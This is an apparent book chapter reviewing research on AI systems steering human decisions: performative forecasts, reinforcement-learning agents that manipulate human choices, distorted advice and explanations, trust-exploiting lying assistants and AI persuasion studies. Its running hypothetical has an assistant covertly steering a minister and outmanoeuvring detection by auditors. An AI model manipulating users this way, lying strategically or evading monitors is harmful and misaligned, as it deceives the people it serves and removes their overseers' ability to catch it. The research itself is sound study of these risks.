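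Public forecasts raise the same problem for whole societies, because a published poll can change how people vote. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that an election forecast can still come true after people react to it, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* showed the same for markets. Let R(P) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes P. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, which is called a fixed point. If P is a share of the vote, the outcome must be at or above the forecast when P is 0, and at or below it when P is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the two must therefore be equal for some P.

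There may be several fixed points. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that forecasting a vote share of *p* for a candidate produces an actual share of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The forecast comes true when 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = *p*, or *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table gives the average squared error on individual votes, counting a vote for the candidate as 1 and any other vote as 0.

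| Published forecast | Actual share | Error on individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster who knows the formula for how voters respond to forecasts can choose whether the candidate wins every vote, half or none, and the forecast will be exactly right in each case. Checking forecasts against results would therefore not reveal that the forecaster had steered the vote. The middle outcome is unstable, since a forecast of 51% produces a share of 51.5%. If the forecaster published each new result as the next forecast, and voters responded each time, the share would climb toward 100%.

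Real electorates are harder to predict than this. The forecaster has to know R, the way people respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and may never learn it (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. A jump in R can also remove the fixed point, the forecast that stays correct once it is published, as happens when a single person always does the opposite of what is predicted. The forecaster is in the strongest position when people imitate each other, as in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everybody does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast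 is possible even when a correct private one is not. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecaster, and they would believe a widely trusted AI.

Computer scientists study such effects as "performative prediction", a term introduced in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The paper distinguishes two goals for a model whose predictions change what it predicts. A *stable* model is the best available for the data its own predictions produce, so retraining it on those data would not change it. An *optimal* model has the lowest error once its effect on the data is included. In the election example, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all stable, but only 0 and 1 are optimal. The forecast of 0.5 comes exactly true but has the largest error on individual votes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) also found that stable predictions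 can be the worst ones.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy could also reward it for making people more uniform, much as Russell argued about algorithms that maximise clicks. This depends on whether the reward accounts for the forecaster's own influence on people. A model that is only retrained on past data may settle into predictions that are far less accurate than they could be.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removed the need for continuity. He proved that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react. Such predictions can be useless for telling one case from another. The forecaster does not need to know R in advance, and instead makes predictions, observes what happens and adjusts.

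### Feedback in place of foresight

This kind of adjustment is the strongest reply to all three limits. Charles's mother did not foresee that he would play games in the basement. When she found out, she said "no more downstairs", and his later grades were As. She needed to notice the problem and know what to do about it, which is much easier than predicting it six years earlier.

A controller needs to predict only as far ahead as its next chance to correct. Suppose the minister's usual cut changes by a random amount each week, typically 1 million. An assistant that never revised its estimate would typically be wrong by about 10 million after 100 weeks, because the typical total of independent random changes grows with the square root of their number. An assistant that revised its estimate every week would typically be wrong by about 1 million. Frequent correction also limits errors in chaotic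 systems. An error that doubles daily grows about a thousandfold in ten days, but it stays small if the controller can cancel most of it every evening.

Defiance is also less of an obstacle when the controller can try again. Asimov's Machines used disobedience as data for the next instruction, and a real system could do the same with a minister who always does the opposite of what it advises. Even random choice gives limited protection. If a minister decides on a proposal by coin toss and the assistant can resubmit it after each refusal, the chance of approval within five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

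A controller that relies on feedback must observe how the person responds, know which way its next action will push them, and act before the error becomes too large to correct. It fails if the person breaks off contact. It can also fail if people detect and correct its influence faster than it can adjust, as when officials check every briefing against independent figures before the minister reads it.

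Learning from a person's reactions fails most clearly with single, irreversible decisions. If the minister signs a treaty that nobody can reopen, or orders staff to switch the assistant off for good, the assistant learns of its misjudgment too late to correct it. Irreversibility can also help the assistant, as in the coin-toss example, where a refusal is temporary but an approval is final. Most large decisions also take weeks of meetings and drafts, so a system can learn from many smaller reactions before the final decision. If the minister decides quickly and out of the assistant's sight, the assistant has to rely on foresight alone.

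## Training a system to steer choices

An assistant that steers by feedback has to learn which briefings influence the minister, and in which direction. Practising on the minister would be slow, and failed attempts might reveal what the assistant was doing. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided both problems by training one system to imitate people and a second to steer the imitation. They then used the second system on real people, which makes their study the clearest laboratory test of the premise that an AI can steer people whose choices it can predict.

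### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli and colleagues started with records of people doing a simple task while nobody tried to influence them. They trained a small neural network, which they call the learner model, to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it, much as Binz and colleagues later did with Centaur. The learner model stands in for a person, condensing that person's history into a few numbers and turning them into a probability for each option. The team's supplement lists between three and ten memory cells per network, depending on the task.

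The team then froze the learner model and trained a steering system against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the simplest task, the steering system received the learner model's summary of events so far, set which options would be rewarded next, and earned a point whenever the model made the choice the team wanted. Simulated players cost little and respond instantly, so the system could practise for hundreds of thousands of steps.

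When real people took over the choosing, the learner model only tracked each person's choices and updated its summary, which the steering system used to plan its next move. This is closed-loop steering, in which the system adjusts to each response, as a thermostat adjusts to room temperature.

The original records had to show how people respond to different rewards, but they could come from people no one had steered.

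### Three tasks

In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each reward they found. The system was trained to steer them toward one square, the target. Before every choice, it decided whether each square would hold a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not just keep paying people for choosing the target. The 157 people in the test picked the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

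People saw only what was behind the square they chose, so the system put rewards on the unwanted side when the person was unlikely to look there. Suppose a player has a 90 percent chance of choosing the target whenever the system assigns a reward to either side. On average, the player will find 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and only 2.5 of the other side's 25. The player will reasonably conclude that the target is better, although both sides held the same number of rewards and the system gave the player every reward they found.

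In simulations, the system also used other tactics. It put several rewards in a row on the target at the start, then gave fewer once the player had settled there, saving the rest for later. If the player switched to the other side, it briefly put more rewards on the target. Some simulated players tended to try the other side once, find nothing and go back, so the system put a reward on the other side just after they had left.

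In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common "go" symbol and not press it when they saw a rare "no-go" symbol. The system could only choose the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the person. The 139 people in the test made 11.7 errors on average, 23 percent more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. The system placed more of the no-go symbols late in the session, when people made more mistakes. It also spread them out, since a dense cluster would probably have made people more careful.

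The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner, played by the steering system. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the system decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to make the players' total earnings equal and tested it on 155. The profit-seeking version earned more than the fair version or a partner that repaid at random, and the fair version left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others.

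The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version also had to steer people's investments. If a person invests *x*, they keep 20 − *x* and the partner receives 3*x*. A repayment *r* makes the round equal if 20 − *x* + *r* = 3*x* − *r*, which gives *r* = 2*x* − 10. For an investment of 10, the equalizing repayment is 10. If the investment is below 5, *r* is negative, so no repayment can make the round equal. The fair version therefore made large early repayments to build trust, so that people would invest enough for it to balance the totals later.

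### Steering with the wrong model

The steering system did somewhat worse with people than with the model it had practised on. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a system to steer Q-learners, simulated players that keep a running estimate of each option's value and usually choose the option with the higher estimate. They then swapped the two systems in simulation, and the first system did much worse with this different kind of learner.

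| System trained to steer | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Real people | 70% |
| Humans | Model of humans | 76.4% |
| Humans | Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | Model of humans | 58.1% |

Most of the gain over 50 percent disappeared with the wrong learner. Successful steering can also make a model less accurate, because it pushes people into situations missing from the original records. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They suggest collecting new data and retraining when steering fails.

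The task with two squares comes from a contest to find out whether mathematical models or psychological intuition steer people better. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to submit reward schedules with 25 rewards per side. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules obey that rule, far too many to test on people. In simulations with Q-learners, a simple schedule that put the target side's rewards first and the other side's last drew 55 percent of choices to the target side. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learners drew 64 percent, and one that also reacted to each choice drew 70 percent. The equivalent schedules optimised for a different model of choice drew 53 and 52 percent, less than the simple schedule.

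The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that designs based on models were the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating earlier choices. The CATIE schedule beat those based on Q-learning and on intuition.

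However, the highest score in the contest came from a psychological hunch. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until the player came back. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. In *Behind RaCaS*, the winners trace the idea to colleagues who kept saying during trial runs that they had figured out the logic. The winners' best fixed schedule scored about 64 percent, not significantly different from the top fixed entry, so CATIE presumably won among fixed schedules.

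A hand-written rule thus did about as well as the trained system of Dezfouli and colleagues, though on a different group of people. Steering evidently requires a correct idea of how people respond, but that idea can come from either a psychologist or a learner model. The trained system's advantage is that the same method worked on three quite different tasks without anyone devising a trick for each.

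Steering also cost people money. Among those who faced the winning entry, people who divided their choices fairly evenly received 28 rewards on average. The others received 24.6, about as many as if they had chosen at random.

### Resistance and detection

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed steering in the two-option and go/no-go tasks with a network of only four units, small enough to map its behaviour completely. The paper looked for fixed points, the preferences the network settles on if the same event keeps happening. For unrewarded choices in the two-option task, steering moved the fixed point from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log odds, a 56 percent preference for one option became a 75 percent preference for the other. Steering therefore changed how people responded to a lack of reward, as well as what they chose on particular trials.

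People with a higher fixed point before steering tended to be less susceptible to it. The correlation was −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in susceptibility. Part of this correlation may be an artefact if susceptibility means the change from the starting point, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower the next time. About 36 percent of people resisted steering, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start.

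George and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden steering. An auditor would fit the small network to the log of each user's behaviour and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the natural range. This requires a comparison group of people who aren't being steered, which could be hard to find if almost everybody used the same few systems. Habits also change for reasons other than steering, and an operator who knew about the test could train a system to keep users within the natural range.

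### Steering through advice

The minister's assistant controls recommendations rather than rewards. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) worked out when recommendations alone can control a decision. In their model, an algorithm recommends *n*, and a person with a fixed way of responding decides *y* = *g*(*n*). The algorithm can bring about a target decision if and only if some recommendation leads the person to make it. For example, if a judge never gives less than two years for some crime, whatever the advice, no recommendation will produce a sentence of one year.

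One of their examples is a loan manager who underestimates high chances of repayment, in effect by taking the square root of the odds. An applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying has odds of 4 to 1, but the manager acts as if they were 2 to 1, or 67 percent. To make the manager act on the true figure, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. This adapts the *t* − *d* correction from the minister's budget to a person whose adjustment is not a fixed amount.

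The algorithm can learn the manager's rule from a period in which it gave only honest advice. This works if the cases vary enough and include two that looked the same to the manager but received different recommendations. Such pairs arise naturally when the algorithm uses information that the manager ignores. Comparing them separates the effect of the advice from that of the case, which may not be possible with a record of past decisions alone. However, Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the general form of the rule, that the manager's decisions contain no noise, and that the manager has no private information.

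A person who knows about the steering can resist it. Suppose the true chance of repayment is 50 percent and the algorithm is designed to get the manager to act on that figure. The manager wants to be lenient to this group of applicants and act as if the odds were twice as good. The table applies Xu and Dean's model to this case, with the algorithm and the manager taking turns adjusting to each other's last move.

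| Step | Who adjusts | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | Algorithm | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | Manager | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | Algorithm | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | Manager | 20% | 67% |

Whoever adjusted last gets the decision they want. As the adjustments continue, the algorithm's recommendations for almost all applicants approach zero and give the manager less and less information.

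If both sides anticipate each other instead of taking turns, Xu and Dean prove that the algorithm can share only coarse information. It recommends a range, such as 40 to 70 percent, and the manager makes the best decision they can with it. The manager would use an exact figure to reach the lenient decision, so the algorithm would have an incentive to distort it, and the figure would not be credible. Knowing about the steering therefore protects the manager but deprives them of precise advice. The result assumes that the manager knows the algorithm's objective, whereas a minister might know only that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

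People may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) left an AI's recommendations unchanged and altered only the explanations. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether it was toxic. The AI gave its own answer and scores that supposedly showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, contributed to that answer.

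Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small network to predict them, with 65 to 79 percent accuracy depending on the task. They then searched for scores that would make a chosen decision most likely, while requiring the total to still support the AI's recommendation. The search began with random numbers and never queried the AI, so the scores did not explain how the AI had reached its answer.

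The hostile version aimed to make people discriminate, for example by judging that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, the altered explanations made people's errors more unequal between groups than standard explanations did, on at least one of two measures. In the fourth, on toxic text, the effect was only marginally significant. A helpful version, which steered people toward a combination of human and AI judgement, improved accuracy in every task except toxic text, where people already did well. Both versions worked in the political bias task even though its network was right only 65 percent of the time, so a mediocre model of individuals can evidently shift the decisions of a group.

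Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. They might have noticed the manipulation if they had been told to look for it. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they could not compare the two, but most users of an assistant are in the same position.

Bad advice is easier to notice when people soon learn the right answer. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. After each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI based on whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to those who were right. The AI was honest for the first ten rounds and was right 75 percent of the time. For the next fifteen, it used a model of the team's trust to plan when to lie. When it lied and the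 player with the best record so far was wrong, it backed that player's answer.

Musaffar and colleagues based one attack on a simple psychological model of trust and another on a neural network. Both attacks harmed the teams, and the one using the network, which predicted trust better, was more dangerous. But the students gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its failures added up. An adviser that lies about checkable facts loses the trust it depends on, so it has to be right often enough to keep people listening. The minister would take much longer than the students to learn whether advice about a data centre had been good.

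### From small tasks to real decisions

Steering is easier in laboratory tasks. In the task with two squares, the system controlled everything people could learn about the options, and a mistake cost a cent. The minister can consult a colleague or read a newspaper, has much stronger reasons to check, and faces some decisions only once. This kind of steering suits choices that people make repeatedly, such as approving routine spending or picking the next video, because repetition provides records for a learner model and chances to correct mistakes.

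Attempts to influence choices outside the laboratory have mostly had small effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for their contest entry, but they also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice, such as a different default. After correcting for the tendency to publish successes, the meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.04. This comparison probably underestimates closed-loop steering, since a typical nudge is the same for everybody and does not react to the individual.

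The effects may not last either. *Rooted in Choice*, an account of research on why people favour one of two seemingly identical options, reports that these personal biases are stable over many months and that feedback changes them only briefly. If steered preferences behave the same way, people will return to their old habits once the steering stops.

Even if the 70 percent success rate carried over, it would be too low for control. A plan that depends on three independent decisions, each with a 70 percent chance of going as intended, would succeed only about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). That is still much better than the 12.5 percent expected if each decision were a coin toss.

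Steering could achieve more than these experiments show. The learner models of Dezfouli and colleagues had at most ten memory cells and followed each person for at most a few hundred choices. The steering systems could change only rewards, repayments or the order of symbols. The minister's assistant has two years of records about one person and can also argue, ask questions and answer objections.

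## How far AI can change minds in conversation

Most large experiments on how much language models change people's views by arguing with them use the same measure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between the average final ratings of people a model tried to persuade and those of a control group.

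Early results suggested that models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which could easily be chance. At that size, a random person from the AI group would be more persuaded than one from the human group about 50.6 percent of the time.

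The studies behind this average varied widely. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single written message rather than a conversation, and several used GPT-3, a model already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, conversations did better than single messages, but twelve comparisons are too few to give much confidence in that result.

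### A contest with experts

A year later, newer models were more persuasive than every group of people researchers tested them against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals. A website then paired them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control model that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The text conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

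| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. The best four won additional prizes of up to £1,000.

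For coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 4.6 in the table uses an average of the AI's results over three experiments. Within a single experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 percentage points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

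In the first two experiments, even the most persuasive of the 275 people had an estimated effect of only 9.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

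The rules may have favoured the AI somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which also stopped debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a colleague the minister has trusted for twenty years might do much better than a champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants received an unexpected £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The AI's advantage therefore extends from questionnaire answers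 to real donations, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing for a data centre. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Why volume helps

The AI's average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote roughly 280.

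To test whether speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models to the debaters' speed and limited their replies to about the same length. The slowed models were as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

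The number of claims predicted persuasion well. Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so false claims seem to have helped about as much as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied.

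Comparing thirteen averages cannot prove that claims cause persuasion, because the groups differed in other ways. Slowing the AI also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost twice as much, which fits the explanation that the AI persuades people by giving them information.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A larger number of claims may also be more likely to include the one that a particular person finds convincing. If so, an assistant that can offer the minister 37 reasons in a quarter of an hour has less need to predict which one will work.

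Facts helped chatbots persuade voters too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The gap in candidate preference between people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides was 2.9 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Telling the chatbots not to use facts and evidence reduced the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

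*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The table shows how much more persuasive different changes made the AI.

| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
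| Selecting the most persuasive reply, openly available models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, models as their developers released them | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Selecting a chatbot's replies works much like the steering systems of Dezfouli and colleagues, but uses arguments instead of rewards. Researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, as much as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with enough records of people changing their minds therefore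 doesn't need the largest model to build a persuasive system.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. However, falsehood did not seem to be the reason people were persuaded, because telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every change in its favour would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. It is debatable whether giving someone more claims than they have time to check still counts as persuasion.

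### What personal data adds

So far, experiments give little support to the idea that knowing a person makes it much easier to change their mind. The scenario of AI that rules by prediction assumes this. The 0.43 percentage points in the table is an average over three ways of using personal information, none of which added more than 1 percentage point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalization reduced the gap between the two sides by 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

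The main evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study with 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 percent of the time when it had personal information, and that its odds of persuading were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. These look like the same result in two forms, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are equivalent to 64.4 percent. Since the comparison changes both the persuader and the access to personal information, it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

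Personal data can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose message A moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 8, while message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them by 9 points on average. Sending each person the better message raises the average to 10, and a model that picks the better message for 70 percent of people raises it to only 9.4 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8). If message A works best for everybody, even a perfect model adds nothing. Facts and evidence seem to be somewhat like a message that works best for everybody, since they work on most people.

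People differ in how much AI changes their minds. In Canada, Lin and colleagues' chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI more. A persuader could use that kind of difference to choose whom to approach, but not necessarily to decide what to say to them.

The measured benefit is also small because even a chatbot that starts with no information learns about the person during the conversation, as people state their objections and it can answer them. The experiments therefore measure what a file on someone adds to talking with them. Binz and colleagues found much the same for prediction. Adding a description of a person to a record of their choices improved predictions very little.

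These studies also used little information about each participant. Hackenburg and colleagues used participants' initial opinions, their reasons for them, and nine facts such as age and party. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting and suggests that personalization may need richer information, such as personality traits or moral values, to work. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Tailored to you* that one earlier study found that messages matched to psychological profiles made people more willing to pay or donate.

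To test personalization, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third received neither. After the first day, people using either personalized version were less inclined to take its advice than the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version that used summaries had none yet, so the instruction to personalize may have put people off, rather than the personal data. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, and the gap narrowed.

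Personalization also made no difference to how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted in a final test. Those who had used the version with a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. Most of the changes over the five days came from repeated use, which affected everyone.

None of these studies used a long record of one person's responses, like the one the minister's assistant has. An AI could use such a record to learn what kinds of argument work on the minister, which it can't learn from age and party membership. It is unknown whether this would add 1 percentage point or 20 to the effect. Nearly all of the effect measured so far comes from a general ability to argue.

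### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on policy rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

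The effect on donations disappeared. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to give. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, and about three in ten participants in the policy experiments did not return. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the AI's remaining lead. The small lasting effect is also evidence that at least some of the original change was real, because people who had only given the answer they thought the researchers wanted would have had little reason to give it again ten months later.

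Earlier studies had followed participants for only a month or two. In the 2025 experiments on British issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the United States, Lin and colleagues found that about 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, by then too small to distinguish from zero.

From these figures, most of the fading seems to happen early. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month and 14 percent of it remained after ten months, about 82 percent would remain after one month (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). The actual figures after one month were about half that or less. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it fits a pattern in which most of the change in people's views fades soon after a conversation and a small part lasts a long time.

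This is poor support for the premise that an AI's influence would last and grow. If a system talked to the minister once in January, the conversation would probably have little effect on a vote in November, after the minister had heard many other arguments. To maintain a change of opinion, the system would probably have to keep returning to the subject. An assistant that briefs the minister every morning can do that, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, whether each conversation only restores what has faded, or whether people start to get annoyed.

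Fading matters less when people decide soon after the conversation. A minister who signs the contract the same evening has committed the 90 million even if all enthusiasm for the data centre is gone by spring. Likewise, the charity kept the donations after the effect had disappeared.

### From an average to one person

An average effect of 12 percentage points could mean that everybody moves by 12 points, that one person in five moves by 60 and the rest don't move, or that half move 30 points toward the target and half move 6 points away from it. In the last case, someone using the system on a particular minister would need to know which half the minister belonged to, because the conversation could move the minister away from the target.

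An experiment of this kind cannot easily distinguish these cases. It shows how a person's rating changed after they talked to the AI, but not how it would have changed after the control conversation. People also answer the same question slightly differently on different occasions. Only comparing the groups removes these influences, and that gives an average effect across people.

Changing someone's opinion also does not always change their decision. Suppose support for a proposal is spread evenly from 0 to 100, people vote for it if they are above 50, and a conversation moves everybody up by 13 points. The 13 percent of people who started between 37 and 50 change their vote. A minister who started at 20 moves to 33 and still votes against. Changing 13 percent of votes is enough to reverse most elections, but the same conversation is not enough for someone who needs this one minister's vote.

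Talking to a chatbot changes few people's votes, but the effect is large by the standards of political campaigning. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was about 3 points higher after a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot than after one with a pro-Trump chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one point for political advertising. A 3-point shift could decide a close election if it carried over to real campaigns, which no study has shown. If all the changes went in one direction, about 97 in every 100 people would still have voted the same way whichever chatbot they had talked to.

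People seem to be much easier to persuade when they hold a view less firmly. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. Most voters had probably thought much less about this than about Trump. A minister also makes many decisions on matters they have thought little about, such as which of two unfamiliar suppliers should build the data centre. An assistant would have more influence over those decisions than over the minister's lifelong convictions.

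Even the best result here falls short of reliable control, since 52 percent of the people who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to the AI. But these systems had only one conversation of about 15 minutes with a stranger, and could not try a different argument the next day. The experiments show that AI can beat expert persuaders in a single attempt, but they did not test how often it would eventually succeed if it kept trying with the same person.

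They also don't show what happens when the person has reason to be suspicious. A warning alone is weak protection. According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters in the three-country study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, yet many changed their views. Distrust of the chatbot's motives protects people better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. That defence depends on people suspecting a bias, which they may not do if the assistant's aims are hidden.

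## Hidden aims, flattery and attachment

An AI assistant can look like a neutral helper while following instructions to steer people toward a choice that benefits somebody else. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* with 233 people, who made either financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict.

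### Hidden aims with and without tactics

Each participant considered three made-up situations, each with one best option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options were products that did not exist, were excessive or made the buyer dependent. The harmful emotional options were disengaging, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and then rated them again.

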